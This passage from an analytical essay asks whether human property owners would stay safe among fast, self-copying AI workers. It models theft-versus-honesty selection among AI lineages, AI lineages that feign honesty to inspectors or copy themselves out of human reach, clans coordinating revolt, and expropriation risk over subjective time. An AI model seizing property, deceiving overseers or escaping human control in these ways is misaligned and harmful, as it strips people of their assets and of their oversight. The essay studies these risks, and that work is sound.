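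Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, compares life at this front with the lives of most wild animals and most humans in history. His colonists have the best technology that physics allows and spend almost nothing on luxuries. Hanson does not discuss dividends for shareholders on Earth, but they would be a luxury too. A colony that paid them would have less to spend on seeds and would fall behind colonies that defaulted.

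Behind the front, some colonists might settle permanently, and their habits could be almost anything, including honouring old debts. Hanson thinks they could hold their oases indefinitely, because even a moderately developed oasis takes far fewer resources to defend than to conquer. The same advantage would protect our solar system against attackers from other stars, but it would not protect human owners against AI workers already living here.

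Hanson gives this picture at least a 5 percent chance of fitting at least 5 percent of our descendants a million years from now. He also assumes that no central government controls who leaves. While the home economy and its technology are advancing quickly, a richer and better-equipped fleet can overtake colonists who break the rules. Once growth slows, colonists who left early keep their lead, and the government can no longer control them. An agreement about distant property would therefore have to be in place and enforced before the first competitive colonists got away.

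### Who gets title nearer home

Inside the solar system, signals take minutes or hours, so a court on Earth could still enforce a contract with a mine on an asteroid, but the rules it would apply are unclear. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but people disagree about what it means for private owners. Pirate Wires (2026) describes it as a ban on ownership and resource extraction and calls for an end to it, but the United States has recognized since 2015 that its citizens may own what they extract from asteroids. Neither the treaty nor the US rule establishes who may collect the Sun's light or how much they may take.

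If the Sun's output were divided equally among everyone alive, each person would get about 2,400 times the energy that all of humanity uses today, but under a rule of first come, first served, most people would get nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the latter case to Russia's expansion between the mid-1500s and 1900, when it used better military technology to increase its territory fifty-fold. Russia still benefits from that land. A country or company that industrialized space first might dominate all the others without attacking anyone, or even making anyone poorer in absolute terms. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend making international agreements well in advance, while other countries can still stop a land grab.

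The United States has by far the best chance of being first to expand into space. In a November 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast, Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the country about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying, and whether the country could use that lead to lock rivals out of space. They also discussed the advantages of starting early, such as access to scarce orbital slots and the ability to build with material already in space. SpaceX has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026, so a single company could own both the rockets and the AI workers they carry. Shareholders in such companies might profit greatly from expansion, while everyone else would depend on governments to tax it or to reserve part of the Sun's energy for them.

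### Relief before, during or after the squeeze

Investors will pay for industry in space only if it earns more than the same money would earn on Earth, so the faster the economy on Earth grows, the harder it is to justify waiting for returns from space. Suppose money invested on Earth grows as fast as the economy, and a project in space takes two years to pay off. At 3 percent annual growth, the project has to return more than 1.06 times its cost. If the economy doubles every year, that rises to four times, and if it doubles every month, to nearly 17 million times.

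Hanson reaches a similar conclusion about leaving the solar system. In two versions of his colonization model, colonists set out in earnest only after growth at home has begun to slow. In a Malthusian economy, growth on Earth would slow because land and energy had become scarce, and tenants would already be paying high rents when the colonists left.

At 3 percent annual growth, expansion into space could bring relief before the squeeze. Industry would have about three centuries to move outwards before energy use matched the sunlight striking Earth, and a mine that took ten years to build would be an ordinary investment. At one doubling a year, relief would probably come during the squeeze. Data centres in low orbit might pay for themselves soon enough to ease some of the pressure on land, but more distant projects might not start until growth slowed. At one doubling a month, energy use would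 match the sunlight striking Earth in 13 months, and a spacecraft typically takes about seven months to reach Mars. Large-scale relief would then come after the squeeze, and could last less than three years before the economy was using all the Sun's energy.

Since monthly doubling is doubtful, relief during the squeeze seems the most likely of the three if AI workers take over nearly all jobs. People who own their land outright could wait for rents to stop rising. Tenants could not, and owners who had to sell in the meantime would not get their land on Earth back when room opened up in space.

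## Selection arguments: what kind of AI worker survives at subsistence

Human owners can wait for rents to settle only if the AI workers around them leave their property alone. Whether the workers do so depends partly on their habits, which competition at subsistence would shape even if nobody intended it to. An AI worker whose habits cost more than they bring in cannot pay for its next copy. After enough rounds of copying, most workers will have whatever habits earned enough to pay for more copies.

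### Preferences that pay for copies

Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, modeled a Malthusian economy where people inherit their preferences. (Ingemar Hansson is not the Robin Hanson of the em scenario.) In the long run, only the preferences that produce the most descendants from the available resources survive, and the population is as large as the environment can support. People with these preferences save at the "golden rule" rate, which gives every generation the highest consumption that later generations can match, and they act as if their descendants' welfare mattered as much as their own.

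Beyond a certain point, saving more reduces long-run consumption. In a textbook economy where 1 percent more capital yields 0.3 percent more output, consumption is highest when people save 30 percent of their income, which is called the golden-rule rate. People who save only 10 percent end up consuming about a fifth less than that maximum, because they have too little equipment. People who save 50 percent consume about a tenth less, because maintaining all their equipment takes so much of their income.

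Real people fit the prediction poorly. *Natural selection and saving* (Collins, 2013) notes that people in rich Western countries save far less than the golden rule requires. One possible reason is that modern conditions are too new for selection to have adapted people to them. In 1994 Hanson called any conflict between present human values and maximum growth, such as Europe's small families, "a temporary aberration".

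Copying would let selection catch up, because a copy starts with its original's values and can make copies of its own at once. Hanson used Hansson and Stuart's model to predict the values of ems, and his *Evolved Preferences* (1997) recommended it again to anyone wondering whether our descendants will want what we want. He expects the winning lineage (a worker and all its copies) to be the one that earns the highest long-run return on its wealth, counting copies, new skills and leisure as investments. Ems that are reluctant to copy themselves end up with little of the wealth and few of the jobs. Ems that copy themselves wildly, because they like having more copies around, are numerous for a while and then fall behind. Hanson therefore doesn't expect ems to become as poor as possible. If a day off makes a worker productive enough to make up for the lost work, lineages that take it outgrow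 those that don't.

Hanson also expects attitudes to death to change, as ems that can accept a high risk of dying replace ems that can't. Suppose a copy costs $100,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of earning $2 million. Nine copies in ten run out of money and lose their hardware, but a lineage that makes a hundred copies spends $10 million and gets back about $20 million. For bets that affect the whole lineage at once, however, Hanson suggests in a footnote that ems would value the return on each short period roughly by its logarithm, which makes losing everything infinitely bad.

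An AI worker that doesn't care about being deleted is hard to deter from stealing by threatening to delete it. A court would have to threaten the wealth of its lineage instead.

### Traits that do not pay

Bostrom warned in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that unrestrained competition among ems could largely rid the future of happiness, humour and even conscious experience, as Shulman summarizes it in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). Shulman adds a way this might happen. When falling behind means falling below subsistence, a lineage can hardly refuse a software change that raises output, even if the change also raises the risk of insanity or altered values.

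Nobody knows whether consciousness uses extra resources, so that part of the warning is speculative. Affection for humans more clearly does, because an em that keeps up with a slow human friend or forgives a human tenant's rent gives up time and money that its rivals invest. By Hanson's reasoning, such affection is a "frill" that selection would remove, yet he relies partly on these friendships to protect human retirees.

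Respect for property may survive better, because it can be profitable. A worker known to be honest borrows more cheaply, and a thief may lose everything. But a lineage that is honest only for profit will stop being honest when honesty is no longer profitable.

### Who does the selecting

Caplan's forecast that humans will stay safe depends on employers choosing which minds to copy. He compares ems to farm animals, "bred for docility", and so sees little reason to fear an organized rebellion. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It), Caplan expects humans to remain in charge of business and politics as long as AI workers are psychologically robot-like.

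Hanson expects lenders, who want their money back, to look for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, who will work hard for very little. Investors can plan ahead, so they could change em values faster than blind evolution would. Hanson also mentions, without recommending it, that someone might try drugs or torture on copies, rerunning the experiment from the same starting point until it worked.

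The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), expects a much worse result from market competition. AI systems differ, pass on their traits when people copy or adapt them, and spread at different rates. Those are the standard conditions for natural selection, which usually produces selfish creatures. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dogs meet the same conditions, yet many breeds became meek and obedient because breeders killed or sterilized aggressive dogs. The two philosophers call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and feral once the animals control it themselves. They think today's AI is domesticated, but agree with Hendrycks that feral AI would be very dangerous.

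They also warn that domesticated does not mean safe, since people have bred some dogs to fight and could build AI for war. The same is true of property, because employers want workers who are docile towards them and lenders want borrowers who repay them. Neither has much reason to care whether the worker respects a stranger's land, and an unscrupulous owner might prefer one that doesn't. Selection for docility therefore protects people against their own AI workers much better than against other people's.

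A self-owning AI worker that buys its own copies is feral by Boudry and Friederich's test, even if it is polite. Lenders can refuse to finance another copy while the worker is in debt, but they can't stop it from buying one once it has paid off its hardware and has savings. So when AI workers pay off their loans, humans lose both the income from the hardware and their say in which workers multiply.

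### Two lineages, one of which steals

Open competition rewards whatever gains resources, including theft when it costs little and carries little risk. A simple model gives an idea of how low the cost and risk must be. Two lineages start with equal wealth and earn the same return on honest work. One respects human property. The other also steals some of it each period, which raises its wealth by an extra fraction s unless it is caught. With probability p, a court catches it, takes back the loot and confiscates a fraction L of its wealth.

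If the court holds the whole lineage liable, a single conviction hurts every copy. Gains and losses then multiply from one period to the next, so long-run growth depends on the average logarithm. The seizing lineage outgrows the honest one when

(1 − p)·ln(1 + s) + p·ln(1 − L) > 0

If the court punishes only the copies it catches, and each copy steals independently, the losses average out across a large lineage. Seizing then wins when

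(1 − p)·s > p·L

The table shows how high the chance of punishment can be before theft stops paying.

| Share of wealth confiscated | Theft adds 10%, whole lineage liable | Theft adds 10%, only the thief liable | Theft adds 100%, whole lineage liable | Theft adds 100%, only the thief liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 50% | 87% | 91% |
| 50% | 12% | 17% | 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 4% | 10% | 23% | 53% |
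| 100% | 0% | 9% | 0% | 50% |

Poverty makes theft harder to deter. Stealing $100,000 adds 10 percent to the wealth of a lineage that has $1 million, but doubles the wealth of one that has $100,000. If the court confiscates half of everything the lineage owns, a 12 percent chance of punishment deters the richer lineage, but deterring the poorer one takes a 50 percent chance. At subsistence, most lineages would have little compared with what human owners have, at least at first.

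Liability matters just as much. If a court deletes only the copies it catches and takes everything they own, theft is still profitable when fewer than one thief in eleven is caught. If the court can take everything from the whole lineage, it needs only some chance of catching the lineage, because it eventually will. Hanson mentioned in 1994 that the law could hold all copies responsible for what any one of them did. He added that copy families could buy insurance against fines, which would spread the losses again, though an insurer would have a reason to monitor the copies.

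Because courts make mistakes, total confiscation after a single guilty verdict would eventually ruin honest lineages too. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model a milder penalty, which cuts the number of new copies humans allow a lineage. Their honest lineage gives up 10 percent of its growth to help humans. A selfish lineage keeps that 10 percent but risks the penalty. A third lineage gives up 15 percent to appear honest, and a fourth gives up 20 percent to copy itself out of human reach. Inspectors misjudge one case in ten. The selfish lineage grows fastest if the penalty is below about 12 percent, and the honest one does if it is between 12 and 56 percent. Above that, the pretender grows fastest because it escapes the penalties that inspectors mistakenly impose on the honest lineage.

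Lo and Zhao also describe how selection could favour good behaviour without punishment. All the copies in a lineage may fail together, for example through a fault in their shared software, and humans may choose to restore lineages that have been helpful. Helping humans then works as insurance. If such failures happen in 2 percent of training cycles and helping reduces growth by 10 percent, the fastest-growing lineage devotes at most 20 percent of its activity to helping. This result assumes that humans judge perfectly which lineages deserve restoring. The incentive also disappears once the AI's own capacity for repair reaches about a fifth of what humans can provide.

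In the two-lineage model, selection can be slow. Suppose theft adds 10 percent to a lineage's wealth but carries a 5 percent chance of punishment, in which a court confiscates half of that wealth. A seizing lineage that starts with a thousandth of the honest one's wealth then needs about 124 periods to catch up. Its advantage would also shrink as it ran out of human property to take, though that would not help the people it had already taken from.

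The algebra shows which lineage wins for given values of s, p and L, but nobody has measured those values for AI workers. The values depend on who runs the courts and how well human owners can defend themselves. *Punish the thief* simulates animals that steal and defend food or territory, which would be an apt comparison only if human owners could fight back.

In the *Punish the thief* simulation, theft fell to very low levels once intruders could judge how fiercely an owner would fight. Slow human owners would need someone else to fight for them.

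### Clans that act as one body

Joint liability treats a lineage as a single agent, and some lineages might behave like one. Shulman's paper describes superorganisms, groups of related ems whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could fill its short jobs with what Hanson calls spurs, all copied from one worker when it was well rested, and Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold. The group can also test teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the best copy and delete the rest. At subsistence, even a modest advantage would let the group outbid workers who insist on their own survival, until those workers can no longer afford hardware.

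Some people may already have the outlook this requires. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teleporter that destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

Poor workers could combine against rich humans much more easily if they belonged to superorganisms. A worker normally has good reason to stay out of a revolt, because it would risk its life for gains that go mostly to others. Copies that share one set of aims don't have this problem, and the clan can keep those aims from drifting by regularly replacing everyone with fresh copies. Shulman imagines a war in which a first strike destroys the enemy but retaliation kills 90 percent of the attackers. Self-concerned individuals would see this as a disaster, while a superorganism would rebuild its numbers on new hardware and treat the losses as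 ordinary turnover. The same loyalty could also make copies reliable police. Shulman suggests that copies of a trusted mind could enforce a liberal constitution, or that joint teams from rival clans could enforce a treaty, though he notes that they could equally maintain a permanent tyranny.

In *Shulman On Superorgs* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that shared values work well in small groups but poorly in large ones. Families and firms share values more than nations do. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and a clan that keeps resetting them all to one version loses that learning. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the same gains more cheaply. An em could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. This would require some selection for ems that accept such deals peacefully, but less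 than total devotion to a clan would require.

Hanson makes a good case against clans that run the whole world, but a much smaller clan could threaten human property. He accepts that copies of one intensively trained em may fill all the jobs in a given range, and that these copies would coordinate more easily. If those jobs include guarding data centres or keeping the land registry, one clan might be enough to threaten human property. On the other hand, a large clan has a fortune and a reputation to lose, so a court can deter it in ways that wouldn't work on a penniless individual.

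Shulman's *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010) extended the argument to any intelligent software. The argument may fit trained AI better than ems, since companies already treat copies of their models much like spurs. Lo and Zhao find that when all copies in a lineage always do the same thing, the fastest-growing lineage is either wholly helpful to humans or wholly selfish, and no longer a mixture of the two.

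### Values that designers choose

Developers choose a trained AI worker's values, or try to, and its copies are exact. Selection needs variation, and Boudry and Friederich point out that Hendrycks doesn't explain where the variation would come from. Developers also borrow from one another's systems and often replace a design wholesale, whereas natural selection works mostly through small inherited changes. For selfishness to evolve by Darwinian selection, it would have to build up over many generations without developers managing to breed it out. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that AI systems will be servile rather than domineering, because people keep the ones that please them.

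But choosing among designs is also selection, as Boudry and Friederich accept, and it can work without any drift. In the contract-lawyer example, three ems in a thousand took over the trade even though nobody's values changed. If ten companies each offer a kind of AI worker and customers keep only the two most profitable kinds, the values of those two spread, whatever the other eight designers intended.

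Customers can also change a trait they never thought about. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to groups of 20 AI agents that differed only in their written instructions. Altered copies of profitable agents replaced those that went bankrupt. When the market charged for the length of answers and ignored whether they were right, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent in 25 rounds, but it did not fall in a comparison group where agents were replaced at random. The agents had no information about the payment rule, so they could not have been scheming.

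The experimenters chose arithmetic because longer working was already known to improve performance on it, so the result shows that the mechanism can occur, but not how often it does. Checking who owns something also takes effort, so buyers who choose AI workers purely on cost might end up with careless or dishonest ones, though nobody has tested this.

Two biologists, Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, and the AI researcher Luc Steels think AI is already moving towards open competition. They argue that a developer is only the first of many selectors. Platforms may favour whatever holds people's attention, and criminals whatever gets past defences. They also argue that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or fur, while developers breed AI for intelligence, the advantage that lets humans stay in control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that selection by many people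 is still breeding. Thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops without any central plan, and chess programs did not become harder to control as they got stronger. The crops are the better comparison, because an AI worker that handles money might gain something by escaping control, unlike a chess program.

Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious threat does not justify delay. They had also warned that imperfect controls select for whatever evades them, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a contest more like the long one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither has won.

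It is also uncertain how long good values would last after humans lost control. In three cases that Lo and Zhao simulated, AI populations typically took between 600 and 2,200 training cycles to settle into the behaviour that competition favoured, or at least 150 years at three months a cycle. But in another example, where helping humans reduces growth by 5 percent per cycle and earns nothing, the size of a fully helpful lineage relative to a selfish rival falls to about 8 percent of its starting value within 50 cycles. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

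*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators should have a measurable test of when an AI system has become able to evolve. For AI workers, one useful measure would be the share of new copies that the workers pay for out of their own savings. As long as that share is close to zero, human owners and lenders decide which AI workers multiply.

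## Probability over time: fast AI workers and slow human owners

Even if each generation of AI workers is very unlikely to seize human property, the risk may add up over the many generations that human owners live through. Caplan raised this objection on Econlib in June 2016. Hanson's ems live through millennia in one human year. Caplan gave each generation a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity and put the resulting chance per human year at "around 40%". He concluded that human dominance would end "with fire and blood" within the lifetimes of the first humans to meet the ems.

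### Where the 40 percent comes from

Suppose each generation has probability p of seizing human property, given that no earlier generation has done so. The chance that at least one of n generations does it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Caplan doesn't state n, but 100 generations give 39 percent, so he probably assumed about 100. The chance rises to 63 percent after two years and 99 percent after ten.

At a thousand times human speed, AI workers would experience 40,000 subjective years in 40 calendar years, four times as long as people have farmed. People who hope to live off their property for those 40 years would need 4,000 generations of AI workers to leave it alone. For a 90 percent chance of that, the risk per generation would have to be about 1 in 38,000, about 190 times lower than Caplan's figure.

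### What counts as a generation

At that speed, with 100 generations a year, each generation lasts only ten subjective years. The result changes a great deal if the 0.5 percent risk applies to something other than a generation.

| What carries a 0.5% risk | Number per calendar year | Chance of expropriation in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten subjective years | 100 | 39% |
| 25 subjective years, about a human generation | 40 | 18% |
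| An em career of a subjective century | 10 | 5% |
| A monthly doubling of the economy | 12 | 6% |
| A new version of a trained AI system every three months | 4 | 2% |

A human generation is a sensible unit for measuring the risk of revolt if revolts come from young people who never agreed to the existing bargain. But ems would rarely have children, and most would be at least 50 and partway through a career of about a century. For trained AI, the version may be a better unit, because all copies of a version start with the same values.

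Economic doublings are a sensible unit of time if property becomes insecure when culture changes. Hanson argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a 2023 post on Overcoming Bias, that cultures have changed at rates roughly matching economic growth. A typical em would experience 83 subjective years per doubling in an economy that doubles every month, while our economy doubles about every 15 years. The *Introduction* to *The Age of Em* therefore describes the em world as more stable than ours for those who live in it. However, farming economies doubled only about once in a thousand years, and many landlords and rulers lost everything between doublings, so a lifetime or a career is probably a better unit than a doubling for the risk of violent seizure.

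The speed is also uncertain. Hanson puts the typical speed within a factor of four of 1,000, so between 250 and 4,000. With ten-year generations, the yearly risk is 12 percent at the low end of that range and 87 percent at the high end.

### Are the risks independent?

Caplan's calculation assumes that a generation is just as dangerous after 99 peaceful ones as after none. But the danger may depend mostly on what ems are like, which people would not know in advance. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that ems would never seize human property, and a 50 percent chance that the risk is 1 percent per generation. The first generation's risk is 0.5 percent, as in Caplan's example, but the risk in later generations is lower. The table compares Caplan's case and this one with two others, in which the risk falls or rises over time.

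| Risk per generation | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5% | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| Even odds of always zero or always 1% | 32% | 43% | 50% |
| Starts at 0.5%, halves every ten generations | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Starts at 0.01%, rises by 0.01 points per generation | 40% | 87% | nearly 100% |

In the second case, each peaceful generation is evidence that the ems are safe. After a peaceful year, the chance that they are safe rises from 50 to 73 percent, and the risk for the second year is 17 percent instead of 39. The total risk over all years never exceeds 50 percent.

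Caplan's own opinions fit this case better than the one he calculated. He expects robot-like AI workers to leave humans in charge, but writes on Bet On It that ems with human psychology would probably do terrible things to the first humans they met. People largely settle which kind to build at the start, rather than choosing again in every generation. Hanson's clans also fit this case, because if copies of the same thousand people do most of the work throughout the era, much of the danger depends on the characters of those people.

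Caplan also gives a reason the risk could rise, which is that within a few of their own generations, ems would develop a separate identity and social network, and they would vastly outnumber rentiers who contributed nothing to the economy. If Hanson is right about shared institutions, the risk could fall instead, because courts and pension funds become harder to abandon once they have worked for centuries of subjective time. A quiet first year would be little comfort if the risk were rising, but if it were falling, nearly all the danger would come in the first few months. Someone living through that year could not easily tell whether the risk was rising or falling.

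All these percentages are guesses. Caplan chose 0.5 percent to make a point rather than deriving it, the even odds and the rates of rise and fall are invented, and nobody has built an em, so its speed can't be measured. The calculation does show that a risk too small to worry one generation of ems can be very large for a human, but whether the chance is 5, 40 or 90 percent is still unknown.

### Hanson's replies

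Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he replied that Caplan had misread him as offering more reassurance than he could, and that his "reasonable hope" was "quite different from 'don't worry'". Caplan answered on Econlib that his own argument implied humans were likely to be wiped out one year into the age of em, and asked Hanson whether it was wrong and, if so, why. This overstated Caplan's result, because he had calculated a 40 percent chance that humans would lose their property, which is less than even and does not imply that they would die.

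On 17 October 2016, Hanson and Caplan debated the resolution "Robots will eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages" at the Soho Forum, a debate series in New York. Caplan reported on Econlib that Hanson eventually admitted to a 30 percent chance that ems would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented on the post that he had "intended to say at most, not at least" and was not sure what he had actually said.

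A 30 percent chance spread over 100 generations comes to 0.36 percent per generation, so Hanson's upper limit is not far below Caplan's figure. Hanson's limit is for extermination, though, and he could consistently give expropriation a higher chance, since people can lose everything they own and survive. Skenazy (2016), in *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?*, gave the public a more soothing version of the debate, summing up the argument about retirees with the words "don't worry", which Hanson had rejected in June. In a later debate about AI in general, *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira gave Hanson's probability of doom as below 1 percent. This need not conflict with Hanson's earlier limit, which concerned what ems would do once they existed.

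Hanson's reading of history gives another reason for caution. In the *Introduction*, he finds that the foraging, farming and industrial economies each doubled between seven and ten times. When a new era began, it quickly marginalized people who owned and worked with the old era's methods of production. An em economy that doubled every month would double that many times in less than a year. Human owners who kept their property when ems arrived would then face whatever era came next. Hanson wrote in his 2023 post that if a decade brought as much cultural change as a thousand years do now, it would be "far from assured" that older minds could retire on their investments.

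### Owners who cannot keep up

The speed of ems would weaken human owners even if nobody broke a contract. While an owner slept for eight hours, an em manager running at the typical speed would live through 11 months. A quarterly report would cover 250 years of the manager's subjective time.

Managers know far more about their company than its shareholders do, and someone who owns a little of every company has no reason to study any one of them. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge argues that owners therefore have limited control, which mostly lets them prevent the worst abuses, and that they would have even less over faster AI managers who coordinate well with each other. Humans could remain owners on paper long after losing any practical influence. Caplan thinks such worries are silly, because nobody pities General Motors' majority shareholders for not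 assembling cars. Hanson is less sure that shareholders are in charge. When an Econlib reader suggested that humans would control the ems from the beginning, Hanson replied that the reader should consider how much "control" stockholders have over public firms today.

Inattentive shareholders do well today partly because auditors, courts and more active investors watch the managers for them. Fast em investors could protect human shareholders in the same way, as long as both held the same shares with the same rights. Humans would lose this protection if managers found a way to pay em shareholders and not human ones.

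Even an honest AI manager could ruin a human owner if the contract charges fees by the AI's subjective years instead of calendar years. An AI running at a thousand times human speed experiences a thousand subjective years per calendar year. If the economy doubles every month, $1 million grows to about $4.1 billion in a calendar year before fees. A fee of 0.1 percent of the fund per subjective year leaves the owner with about $1.5 billion, but a 1 percent fee leaves only $177,000 because the fund earns just 0.8 percent or so per subjective year.

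### Interest and law in fast time

That 0.8 percent is also the interest rate as a typical em would see it. Economists often relate interest rates to patience and growth through the Ramsey rule, which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use in an EA Forum post to ask whether markets expect advanced AI:

r = ρ + σg

The interest rate is r, and ρ is how strongly people prefer to have things sooner, which includes the chance that they will die before they can enjoy them. The growth people expect is g, and σ measures how quickly extra income loses its value to them as they get richer. For an em that always earns about its running cost, g is close to zero, so it would save at 0.8 percent only if its ρ was no higher than that. A human only has to wait a month to double the money. Unless selection has made ems extremely patient, slow humans would be natural savers in a fast economy, and ems would have reason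 to borrow from them.

A human who believed Caplan's figure might still leave the money invested, because a 39 percent yearly chance of losing everything adds only about 50 percentage points to ρ, while monthly doubling amounts to a continuously compounded interest rate of more than 800 percent a year. If the economy grew by only 5 percent a year, the same risk would be a strong reason to spend the money at once.

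Ems may come to see their debts to humans as ancient history. In the discussion of *Video Robin Hanson Uploads Economics 101*, a commenter asked how people would cash out if ems decided not to honour those debts. At the speed the commenter assumed, 500 subjective years a month, a two-week-old investment would be older in em time than the United States. At Hanson's typical speed, it would be about 38 years old. Another commenter replied that workers don't rob retirees because "non-retiree" is too shallow a category to hold a political coalition together, just as right-handed people have never united to rob the left-handed. This is a good answer for retired ems, but a weaker one for humans if Caplan is right that humans and ems would soon have separate identities.

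Human owners would also struggle to keep up with the law. If an em legislature revised property law once every subjective decade, humans would face a new version every three or four days. A 30-day deadline for contesting a claim to someone's land would keep ems waiting for 82 subjective years. If ems shortened the deadline to 30 subjective days, the human owner would have 43 minutes to respond.

Humans also could not count on outvoting ems. Hanson thinks that giving each em one vote would work badly, but that weighting votes by speed might be feasible. If votes were weighted by speed, eight billion humans would have as many votes as eight million typical ems, in a world with many billions of ems, perhaps trillions.

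### Retired ems as allies

Retired ems would also run slowly, and how long they live would depend mainly on how long em civilization stays stable, since a collapse or revolution could kill them. Hanson told MIT IDE that humans and retired ems would both "care greatly" about what came after the em era.

If the long-lived workforce doubled every month and every member retired after exactly a subjective century, there would be about three of these retirees for every four workers. But because retirees would run at human speed, speed-weighted voting would give each of them a thousandth of a typical worker's vote, and all of them together less than 0.1 percent of the votes.

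In *The Ghosts Of Em*, Hanson compares slow retirees to ghosts, which one can talk to with some trouble but which "aren't very useful as allies". The retirees have less wealth and status than working ems and are slower to respond to events or coordinate with others. A working em is usually wise to ignore them.

This probably underrates retirees, because they have fast relatives. A working em in the John clan knows that it will one day be a retired John, so the clan has a motive to protect retired ems' savings, as well as the money and influence to do it. But the clan could write a law that protected those savings and left out everyone who had never been an em. Humans would be safer if they kept their money in the same funds as retired ems, under the same rules, because it would then be hard to rob one group without robbing the other. Humans would not have this protection if the workers were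 trained AIs that never retire.

### Trustees, slow clocks and emigration

An owner who can't keep up could hire a fast AI trustee to read every report, vote the owner's shares and contest a claim within 43 minutes. But an owner who checked on the trustee once a month would have 83 subjective years of decisions to review, and might have little to go on besides the trustee's own account. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* describes a possible outcome in which algorithms run companies and an algorithm also controls the venture capital fund that owns them. These companies could keep trading with one another with hardly any connection to what people want.

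Hanson's short-lived spurs suggest a partial remedy. The owner could store one trusted mind and start a fresh copy for each task, so that no copy served long enough to develop interests of its own. Copies of an unrelated mind could audit the work. These short-lived copies would learn little from experience and could do nothing about a revolution, but they would be much harder to corrupt than a single manager who served for centuries.

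The law could also let ems change human property rights only at one session each calendar year. If each session carried Caplan's 0.5 percent risk, the chance of legal expropriation would be 0.5 percent a year and 18 percent over 40 years. But ems would have to wait a thousand subjective years to correct a bad law, and might break it instead. They would find the delay easier to accept if they could still change their other laws at their own speed.

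If ems existed, humans could try to become ems. In the same MIT IDE interview, Hanson advised people to consider teaching their children to be "willing and ready to emigrate" to the em world. Becoming an em would greatly reduce the risk per subjective year. With Caplan's numbers, expropriation comes after about two calendar years on average, which a typical em would experience as 2,000 years. But running at that speed costs a thousand times as much as running at human speed, and the newcomers would have to live on savings or compete for work with the most productive clans. The first scans would also destroy the brain.

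Once scanning was safe, a rich owner could remain human and appoint an em copy of themselves as trustee. The copy would at first want exactly what the owner wanted. After one calendar year, it would have managed the fortune for a thousand subjective years and might well think of the money as its own.

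## Game theory and law: would AI workers respect human property?

An em trustee that thought of a human's money as its own might still leave it alone if taking it would put the trustee's savings at risk. Much of Hanson's case for human property depends on this kind of self-interest. In 1994 he asked why short people do not rise up one night and kill all the tall people. They could if they worked together, but some of their best friends are tall, and blond people might be the victims a week later, and "who knows where it would all end?"

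Hanson, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, extended the argument to AI in general. Organizing a majority against a minority takes a lot of effort, so the minority has to own enough to make it worthwhile. One success also makes the next attack easier to organize, which gives everyone else a reason to oppose the first. A minority that lives among the majority will hear of the plan early, and can retaliate against the organizers or suggest a different victim. Hanson sees no more reason for AI to rob humans than for workers to rob pensioners, if AI becomes powerful gradually and shares laws and social ties with humans, as he had advised for ems.

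Hanson cares more about shared law than about shared values. Someone choosing a country to retire to would worry less about the inhabitants' opinions than about whether they respect a foreigner's savings, and Hanson thinks people should judge future AI in the same way. *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010) argues that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace among strangers who want very different things. These methods depend on making commitments and checking that others keep them, and hardly at all on sympathy. *Chalmers Reply #2* recommends enforcing retirement and bequest contracts so consistently that breaking them would weaken every other contract. Later generations would then hesitate to cheat the old, whatever they thought of them.

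### Property as a focal point

Hanson's retirees have friends and relatives among the working population. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the automation company Mechanize, defends a version of the argument that applies to humans who do no useful work and live entirely off income from their property, whether or not any AI likes them.

Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war against them. Assadi thinks they refrain from taking everything Alaskans own mainly because doing so would make everybody's property insecure. Owners elsewhere would worry that they might be next, and people work less when they expect to lose what they produce.

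This is a coordination game, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. Drivers can all keep left or all keep right, but each needs to know which side the others will choose. A focal point is the choice that everyone expects everyone else to make. Assadi argues that the existing property system is a focal point, and that AI owners who grew rich within it would have to keep it, because an attack on human titles would cast doubt on all the others, including their own. If so, human property could be safe without depending on AIs' affection for humans, human military strength or trade.

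Assadi cites the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish most private property between 1918 and 1921 as evidence of the damage done by a breakdown of property rights. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview by Daniel Filan, he said that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so expropriation caused only part of this decline. The Bolsheviks also took property from peasants and factory owners whose work the economy needed. Taking land from people who only collect the rent need not disrupt production nearly as much.

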